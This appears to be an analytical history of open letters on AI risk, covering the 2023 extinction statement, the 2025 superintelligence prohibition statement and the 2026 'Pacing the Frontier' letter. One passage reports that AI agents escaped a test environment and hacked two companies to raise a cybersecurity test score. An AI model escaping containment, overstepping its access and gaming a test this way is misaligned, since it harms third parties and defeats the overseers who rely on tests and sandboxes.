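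The executives had made more specific proposals elsewhere, however. Roose notes that a week earlier Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had suggested an international body for AI safety, modelled on the agency that oversees nuclear energy. Altman had also supported government licences for makers of the most powerful models. He was less welcoming of rules written by others, and according to DW he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, before partly taking that back. It is therefore more plausible that he signed a vague sentence to keep control of the details than to avoid all discussion of policy.

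Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. Altman had already warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI, so he had little left to reveal. A young academic had more to lose, because people in the field Krueger described thought the subject could damage a career.

A second group of critics thought the statement distracted from harms already happening. The linguist Emily Bender, who had objected to the pause letter's use of her work, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. If so, they argued,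 more urgent risks deserved more weight, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments. Schneier, who had signed the statement, quoted them and agreed.

The Center replied in its press release that it was "crucial" to address present harms too. A week later, it argued that the same measures could often deal with both kinds of risk. It cited the AI Now Institute's call to make AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems do. Such a rule would apply both to systems that infringe copyright and to systems that help people make chemical weapons. The Center also backed the institute's proposal that people should be able to override an AI's decisions, which could guard against bias now and loss of control later.

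This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two sets of policies must compete, but a weaker answer to a complaint about attention, because the Center discussed present harms in a press release and a newsletter, while the sentence it asked everyone to repeat mentioned only extinction. The headlines that surprised Schneier were also about extinction.

The third complaint was that the statement named no policy. Hendrycks did not dispute this, and told *Fortune* he hoped the sentence would "inspire additional thought" about measures that could reduce the risk. He argued that even people who worked on AI thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when many privately had concerns. He told Vincent that all parties would first have to acknowledge the risks clearly, much as everyone already recognised that a nuclear arms race was bad for the world.

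The first of his argument's two steps has much more evidence than the second. People with private fears did come forward together, and after that the subject was harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. The second step was that policy would then follow. But people who agree that a danger exists can still disagree completely about the remedy, and the statement did not help them choose one.

### How governments used the sentence

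The White House became more careful within two months. According to *AI will kill us all* (2023), Jean-Pierre did not laugh when reporters asked her about the statement, but she would not say whether President Biden also believed AI could lead to extinction. She said only that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the administration took reducing its risks seriously.

The Center also saw the government's new plan for AI research as a sign of change. The plan called for work on the "existential risk" from AI that could match people across most tasks, but the White House published it on 23 May, a week before the statement. It may show that American officials were becoming more worried, but the published sentence cannot have been the cause.

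Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In June the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* quoted the UN Secretary-General as saying that we "must take these warnings seriously".

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. She then urged the parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and called for a global panel on AI similar to the one that assesses climate science. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. This was consistent with the sentence, but it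 would have dismayed many of the people who had signed the pause letter.

Sunak (2023) came closest to giving the statement as a reason for a decision. He quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He called the loss of control over AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and said that people did not need to lose sleep over it. But he said that because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the danger, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He could not have made that argument using the pause letter, because the heads of the biggest developers had not signed it.

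He then announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. He said the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A signer who had hoped for strict rules could not accuse him of misusing the sentence, because testing models is a way of mitigating risk.

The statement probably made the institute easier to justify, but probably did not cause its creation. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government had announced in April 2023, a month before the statement, with £100 million of funding. By October Sunak also had his own government's analysis of the risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. No official has said that a particular measure would not have happened without the 22-word statement.

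Sunak asked other governments to sign on to a weaker claim than the one the Center had put to its signers. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, describe how he tried before the summit to get governments to agree that AI could do "catastrophic harm", a phrase that covers disasters far smaller than extinction. At the summit, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told Brownell's publication that "everyone acknowledged" the potential risk to humanity's existence, and that he was considering a safety institute for Canada as well. Krueger later told the Canadian parliamentary committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to prevent extinction, and he asked for immediate action to slow or pause AI development.

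## Two calls in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence

Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen could both quote the extinction statement because it named no remedy and so was compatible with whatever they already planned. In 2025, two groups of organisers each tried to write a similarly short statement that did name a remedy. The Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement on 22 October, and tens of thousands of people signed it within days. Before that launch, Ishual and colleagues had privately circulated a single sentence supporting a ban.

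### A prohibition in 30 words

The superintelligence statement is eight words longer than the extinction statement. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

A paragraph of context on the *Statement on Superintelligence* website lists what people fear from superintelligence: economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, risks to national security and, last, extinction. Ramón Brena, who had refused to sign the extinction statement, could have signed this one without contradicting himself. The institute asked signers to accept a weaker claim about the danger than the Center for AI Safety had, but to support a much larger demand.

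It did not specify who should impose the prohibition. In practice only governments could, which made it easier for company heads to accept than the pause letter. A law would stop their rivals at the same time, and they could sign and keep working until one passed. Thezvi, who signed, also pointed out that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time.

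The conditions allowed people with opposite hopes to support the same statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Yoshua Bengio on what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". He would probably have been reluctant to sign a permanent ban. Stuart Russell called the text "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry and Yuval Noah Harari thought that people did not need superintelligence at all. They gave up little by accepting the conditions, especially if they expected that the conditions would never be met.

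The institute set no test for either condition. It did not say who would decide whether scientists agree, or what share of them would count as a broad consensus. Existing surveys would not settle whether there is one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Someone could read the other 62% as a majority for going ahead, or read the 38% as evidence that the field has no consensus on safety.

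The institute also didn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure that agreement. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the text was an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever.

Even the institute's descriptions of superintelligence differ. The website describes AI that outperforms everyone at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release describes AI that does so at "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and office work but was bad at tasks involving images might meet the second description but not the first.

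### Who signed

More than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed the statement when it came out, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports over 15,000 signatures later that day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The statement's page showed 71,390 in late July 2026, so about nine in ten of those signatures had arrived in the first ten days.

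That total includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A forum post also titled *Statement on Superintelligence* noted on launch day that Ekō seemed to check names less strictly. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives a higher figure of 134,015, which was the same in February and June 2026, so it cannot be a running count. It may include petition signatures that the institute later left out. The lower figure is better to use because it comes from the page where people sign.

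The signatories' political range was unusual. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Hardin also lists two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, a former president of Ireland, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

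Some signers had refused earlier appeals, though not always because of the wording. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who fund AI safety research say they had avoided petitions for a pause because they hoped AI companies would make more progress on safety. They changed their minds after a month in which they thought AI had advanced far beyond what anyone was prepared for. They call the statement a request for a pause, which suggests that its exact terms mattered less to them than how fast AI was advancing.

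Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of those companies did not. Tegmark says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally offered the statement to the head of every US frontier AI company and that none signed. Their absence is therefore easier to interpret than Elon Musk's absence from the extinction statement.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had already come close to endorsing the statement. All three had said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time. But a company that slows down can usually decide for itself when to speed up again, whereas under the prohibition it would need the agreement of scientists and the public. An executive could sincerely want more time and still not want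 to give up that decision.

### The charge of vagueness

The best-known critic of the statement was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and the main author of the US government's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark on the subject in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. In exchanges collected by thezvi, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any version precise enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign".

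Ball thought supporters could put the prohibition into practice in two ways, both bad. If countries acted separately, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. If they acted together, they would need a global body strong enough to stop everyone, and he feared how it might use that power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

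Ball also disliked the condition that the ban would last until someone proved the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that the organisers added the condition to win over people like Ball. Thezvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, a condition that reassures some readers can alarm others, because it makes a declaration of values sound like a procedure.

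Tegmark replied that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In his own post he made the same argument about laws against child pornography, whose details legislators and experts worked out only after broad agreement that some ban was necessary. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended declaring a shared aim first and designing policies later.

This is a good answer to the complaint about missing definitions. It is less convincing on enforcement, as Ball pointed out, because restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Inspectors can see a child working at a factory machine, but they would have to recognise a dangerous AI project before the system existed.

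### What a prohibition would involve

Scher and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, cite the superintelligence statement and describe what its prohibition could look like in practice. They also drafted the text of an international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on the council that governs it. The coalition would limit training runs according to the number of arithmetic operations they use:

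- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²², developers need no approval.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

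Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. They would therefore also outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. This is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

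The plan would prohibit far more than superintelligence. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the computation the plan would allow, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because they want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Someone who signed the statement on Russell's understanding that it was hardly a ban might be startled by the plan. The plan is also hard to reconcile with thezvi's expectation that AI development could continue almost unaffected for several years.

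Ball was therefore right that a workable version would be harder to sign. It is less clear whether he was right to worry about power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the authority to inspect data centres and track researchers, but they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. The strength of that argument depends on whether a company could build a superintelligence that obeyed it, which Scher and colleagues themselves think is unlikely on the present course.

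They also suggest conditions for ending the halt. Researchers would need years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need controls against misuse and an internationally monitored development project. These conditions make the statement's first condition somewhat more specific, but they don't include public support.

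Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately. They admitted that political will was missing and proposed starting with smaller steps, such as transparency between countries. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes mixed progress at the United Nations the following September. Twenty-two countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump, whose country would have to lead the coalition, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

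Others have since supplied details too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Kokotajlo, proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040. Aguirre, by then the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, called on every country to license AI systems both before companies develop them and before they release them. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Tegmark had recommended this order, with the general demand first and the rules later.

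Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, went further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. His bill with Congressman Greg Casar drops both of the statement's conditions and makes the ban permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

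The bill also shows how much a ban's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at essentially everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might count as artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that this definition already made Astra illegal.

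Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of AI companies publicly backed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But its two sponsors were both leading progressives, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Both Bannon and Rice had signed the statement. A sitting politician risks more by sponsoring a bill than a former official does by signing a petition, so the two lists are not strictly comparable. Even so, the contrast fits Ball's prediction that fewer people would endorse a precise version.

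### The sentence some researchers would not sign

The ban statement that Ishual and colleagues circulated had the narrower purpose of showing politicians and the public that many people who had worked on technical AI safety favoured a ban. A policymaker had told Ishual that the extinction statement did not clearly show this. It could be read as a request for more money for the signers' own research. The new sentence therefore had to include a demand, and the organisers hoped for 100 to 300 signatures.

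Some of those who declined to sign objected to an ambiguous word. The organisers answered that a short text cannot contain everyone's distinctions, and that changing a word would mean going back to everyone who had already signed. Others wanted to state their position in their own way. The organisers replied that each person's favourite wording was probably acceptable to very few others, and that signers could publish their reservations elsewhere. But they agreed that people should not sign if the sentence misstated their views. Under that rule, Bruce Schneier would not have signed the extinction statement.

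The demand for a ban put off a second group, who would not support a permanent one or wanted to know how it would end. The organisers pointed out that their sentence did not mention permanence. They wanted a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or ozone-depleting chemicals. They argued that every ban can already be lifted if scientists come to agree that it is unnecessary, the public supports lifting it, and politicians act. They conceded that this can take too long, and gave nuclear power as an example.

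Their default way of ending a ban closely resembles the two conditions in the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute spelled out what Ishual and colleagues took for granted, using 20 of the statement's 30 words. That probably answered people who feared a permanent ban, but it made the text harder to remember and gave Ball something specific to attack. A commenter suggested shorter wording, "some form of global ban or pause", which leaves open how long the halt would last.

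Some researchers felt that policy lay outside their expertise, or that they weren't experts at all. The organisers replied that policymakers need clear signals from specialists before they make difficult decisions. They offered to list signers by the jobs they had held, so that nobody had to claim more authority than they had.

Others wanted to save the safety community's limited influence and goodwill with politicians. A few wanted to wait until a catastrophe made politicians more willing to listen. Ishual and colleagues thought waiting was a mistake, because a crisis helps only those who have already made their case. They argued that if researchers kept quiet, opponents could keep calling the ban a fringe idea even if most experts supported it. As evidence that early statements keep their value, Ishual reported still finding the extinction statement useful in conversation two years after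 its release.

The history of the pause letter supports the people who were worried. Thezvi was at first glad that the letter existed but later decided that this was a mistake, because opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including many who had never wanted a pause. A failed demand can evidently reduce the influence even of people who did not sign it. Ishual and colleagues were right that silence also does harm, but they had no way to show that it does more harm than a failed demand.

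### Consulting first and signing together

One commenter thought the organisers had caused the refusals by writing a sentence and then asking researchers to sign it. The commenter argued that researchers try to say exactly what they believe, while organisers think about how a text will come across in public. The commenter thought it would have been better to ask the most important intended signers what they would accept, then draft a text that was sure of some support and expect to revise it several times. Scientific bodies write position statements in much this way, revising until no signer has a major objection.

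The commenter guessed that the Center for AI Safety had done the same with the extinction statement. The Center did show its sentence to a few prominent researchers first, though they may not have changed it. Another commenter, who had quietly collected names for the superintelligence statement before its launch, believed that its organisers had also secured some major signers early.

Prior consultation also has drawbacks. The people consulted may insist on qualifications that make a sentence accurate but forgettable, and the organisers lose some control over the statement's demands. Consultation also does little to satisfy people who were not consulted. Bengio and Russell were consulted before the pause letter, but many others still objected to its details.

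Ishual and colleagues suggested conditional signing for people who accept the wording but fear signing alone. Each person promises to sign once a certain number of peers have. Tegmark made a similar offer for the superintelligence statement after someone at a leading AI company told him he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Employees could email Tegmark to say they would sign if, for example, five or ten colleagues did too.

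Suppose six employees of one company each promise by email to sign if five others do. No names are added to the list until the sixth promise arrives, and then all six can appear together. No one has to go first, and if too few people promise, no one is exposed, provided that the person collecting the promises keeps them secret. In this case that person was also the president of the organisation running the campaign, so a nervous employee had to trust him with information an employer might want.

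## The July 2026 request for tools to slow AI development

Employees who feared for their careers could support the superintelligence statement privately by promising Max Tegmark that they would sign once enough colleagues had. Nine months later, on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with the signatures of 1,134 employees of AI companies, more than three quarters of them named. It was much easier for them to support than a prohibition. It asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

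Events had also made people more willing to sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic had called in June for an internationally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Some people who signed a week later might have refused to sign the same text in the spring.

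### How the wording admitted more people

The text is about 150 words long and makes a single request. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, so society might need more time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier".

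In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited the letter's success partly to its distinction between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. The key phrase is that society "may need the option to buy time". People who see a one in ten chance of needing a slowdown and people who think one is overdue both have good reason to want that option.

Dean Ball, the best-known critic of the superintelligence statement, signed this one. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it "would be negligent". In 2025 he had complained that nobody could explain how a prohibition would work. The pacing statement is a request for that missing explanation. Ball had also become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which endorsed the text, so the wording may not be the only reason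 he signed.

The word "pace" also helped, because it means controlling the speed of development, which could still be high. A pause means stopping, and opponents had spent three years mocking people who had asked for one. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a follow-up by thezvi, Ball says that most signers he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless someone can turn the engine off.

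Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, said when she signed that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic thought pacing could mean only that the industry should put more of its effort into safety, without doing less research.

The phrase "emerging risks" is just as broad, covering both a model that hacks another company and one that might end humanity. Extinction does not appear in the text, so someone who shares Ramón Brena's doubts about it could have signed the request if they accepted that automated research might get out of control. The request also applies only to the frontier of automated AI development, which reassures people who want better chatbots or medical tools as soon as possible.

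The request was addressed to the government, so signers did not have to demand anything of their employers. This also suited the problem they described, because rival companies may break competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both pointed out. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the request the first such letter that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the companies could not do on their own.

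Critics saw this as an excuse. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signers could not have stopped anything, but Dario Amodei could at least have stopped Anthropic. Whether he should have depends on how dangerous the situation was. After the Hugging Face attack, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation was already dangerous enough for a company to stop alone, and that others would then find it easier to follow. The signers had instead endorsed the assumption that competition puts a company that stops alone at too great a disadvantage.

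One clause links the request to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". This probably refers to a voluntary federal review of new models. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* reports that the review began on 2 July under an order President Trump signed in June. Thezvi read the clause as a pitch to the White House, since officials could treat the request as an extension of their own policy.

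Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the text. The organisers thus roughly followed a commenter's advice to Ishual and colleagues to find out what the most important signers would accept before finalising the wording. OpenAI employees could be fairly sure that their company would not object to a text it had helped write. But OpenAI also had a chance to keep out anything it disliked, and the public cannot see which phrases it changed.

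### Who signed

The list grew quickly at first. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reports 1,273 verified signers on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August. Nearly all came from four companies. In akrolsmir's copy of the launch-day list, 533 people are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Thezvi noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

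The senior signers included:

- from Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- from OpenAI, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen
- from Google DeepMind, the chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon
- from Meta, the chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, had signed by early August. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* also names DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

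Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Zhao signed this request. Meta itself did not join him. On the day the request was published, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic pointed to its research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI was more guarded about timing, writing that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow down or to pay for the tools.

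Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed are rough. He counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name and relied on LinkedIn, where people enter their own employer.

Google's figure is the least reliable. Trask divided 199 signers by 10,219 staff, a plausible total for DeepMind but far too low for Google, which employs well over 100,000 people. The signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. DeepMind's share on that day was therefore probably below Trask's 1.9%, and Google's as a whole was a small fraction of 1%. Anthropic's figure has no such mismatch, and its lead over the others is too large for errors in LinkedIn's data to explain.

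About 4% of the staff Trask counted had signed by the first evening. A much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed, which led Thezvi to think the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If so, the list is a better guide to what research leaders were willing to support than to what employees overall thought.

### Anonymous signatures and personal comments

An anonymous signer appears on the list as, for example, "Anonymous — Meta". They accept the same account of the danger and make the same request of the government as every other signer. But their personal risk is much lower, because colleagues, journalists and future employers do not find out who signed. They only have to trust the organisers to keep their name secret.

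The 267 anonymous entries on the first day made the list about 30% longer than the 867 names alone. They were useful to other employees because a worried engineer at Meta, for example, could see that some colleagues shared her worry, though not which ones. The anonymous entries could not add prestige, since nobody can recognise an anonymous expert.

Some Anthropic staff signed anonymously even though the company backed the text and its chief executive had signed it, so fear of the employer cannot be the whole reason for withholding a name. They may have wanted to avoid attention from the press or politicians. Employees might also have felt some pressure to sign a text their boss supported, but any such pressure was not very effective, since about nine in ten people at Anthropic had not signed by the first evening.

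Signers could also add a personal comment, and seventy of them, about 6% of signers, had done so by the end of the first day. The website presents these comments as personal views that do not necessarily represent any company's. Ishual and colleagues had lost signers who wanted to state their position in their own words, and comments let such people do so without changing the text for anyone else.

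The request's signatories disagreed with one another a good deal. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe AI was yet advancing at a dangerous pace. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

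Several signers commented on the purpose of signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs could see that the others wanted to slow down too. His comment went further than the statement, which could not show how many of the others wanted to slow down.

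Journalists quoted the dramatic comments more often than the cautious ones. Axios and The Next Web both quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", and neither mentioned Hadfield. The comments let each signer be precise, but they also made the group look more alarmed than the agreed text did.

### Could the text have been stronger?

Thezvi claimed that the text was on the "Pareto frontier" of a letter's content and who will sign it, meaning that any bolder version would have lost signers and that gaining more signers would have required weakening it.

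Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but said "ultimately it's still softpedaling". He praised its plain warning about automated research and was glad the statement existed. He then went through it clause by clause, and thezvi answered most of his objections.

| Wording | Soares | Thezvi |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Far too mild, when some experts put the risk of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others above 90% | Agreed that this was the most understated sentence |
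| "To realize AI's potential" | Makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh a reading, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| "emerging risks" | Readers think of recent hacking, while signers may mean human extinction | Ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so |
| Security measures and oversight | Little use against a superintelligence that improves itself | Necessary but not sufficient |
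| "work already underway" | Pretends that the companies have the problem under control | Ties the request to existing White House policy |
| "pace" | A weasel word | A very good choice |

Soares also offered a replacement sentence, which said that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi preferred this to the published sentence but expected the word "stop" to put off many signers. He was probably right, since McCoy signed while declaring that he was "not in favor of stopping", and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. Others would have accepted the stronger sentence. The AI Daily Brief reports that one of the best-known signers, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon, would have pressed a magic button for a worldwide slowdown that day.

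Nobody showed potential signers a bolder draft, so the claim about the Pareto frontier is an untested judgement. Thezvi's own comments are slight evidence against it. It seems unlikely that many people would have withdrawn if "AI's potential" had become "AI's potential upside", so the organisers could probably have made the text slightly more candid without losing much support.

The two men also disagreed about which text on the frontier to prefer, and counting signatures can't settle that. Many texts can be on the frontier, including a blunt one with 200 signers. Thezvi preferred a text with wide support because he thought the urgent task was to start preparing, and people with very different fears could agree on that. Soares cared more about whether the public would understand how worried the experts were.

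One signer's views were good evidence for his point. Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed the text and thought it close to the best possible for that level of agreement. But Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he stressed that the number was very approximate. A reader who saw only the words "not guaranteed" would not have guessed that figure.

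### Readers who saw a call to stop

Many people missed the distinction between preparing to slow AI development and actually slowing it. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that senior staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Thezvi complained that opponents' first move was to ignore the distinction, whether or not they had noticed it.

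The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but the signers had asked for an international effort because they thought nobody would slow down alone. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied to this kind of argument in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He thought China's government shared the interest in keeping AI under control and that both sides would need ways to verify an agreement. He admitted this would be very difficult.

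Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. O'Callahan believed that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. The engineers may well have been, but the executives who endorsed the text could still have had commercial motives. The statement was too vague to show who would gain from the tools.

Supporters of a pause also stretched the text. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their top scientists had called for "a pause button". He quoted the statement's warning about losing control and demanded that the companies pause at once. "A pause button" was close to what the statement requested, since a tool for slowing AI might also be able to stop it, but the statement did not call for using it immediately. Hadfield had signed on the understanding that it was not yet time to do so, and Sanders was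 now using the list of signatories to argue for an immediate pause.

### What followed in Washington

The signers had not defined the tools, and outsiders soon began to propose specifics. On 5 August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which defined pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given territory. They spent most of a week on possible American rules, which they hoped could later grow into an international agreement. Thezvi's two favorites among their options were requiring companies to make a documented case that a system is safe and requiring them to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety.

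Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested a consortium of AI companies with a narrow exemption from competition law. It would pay for independent testing and for monitoring of models that companies use internally, and would enforce agreed delays. Researchers at MIRI reported that an outsider with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. This could in principle let inspectors check whether a company ran the computation it declared.

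Readers of thezvi's first post disagreed about whether the letter would influence the US government. One thought that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and doubted that this one could sway a government so unwilling to share control of AI with international bodies. Another, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials can cite them to justify acting.

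Congress was already considering rules for frontier AI when the statement appeared. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) had described a House bill for federal oversight the day before, so the statement did not prompt that bill. However, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu connected the statement to a proposed "kill switch" bill.

The signers wanted to build on federal work that was less solid than their wording suggested. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government's AI testing centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in early August the administration was working with companies on safety measures that it kept confidential, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

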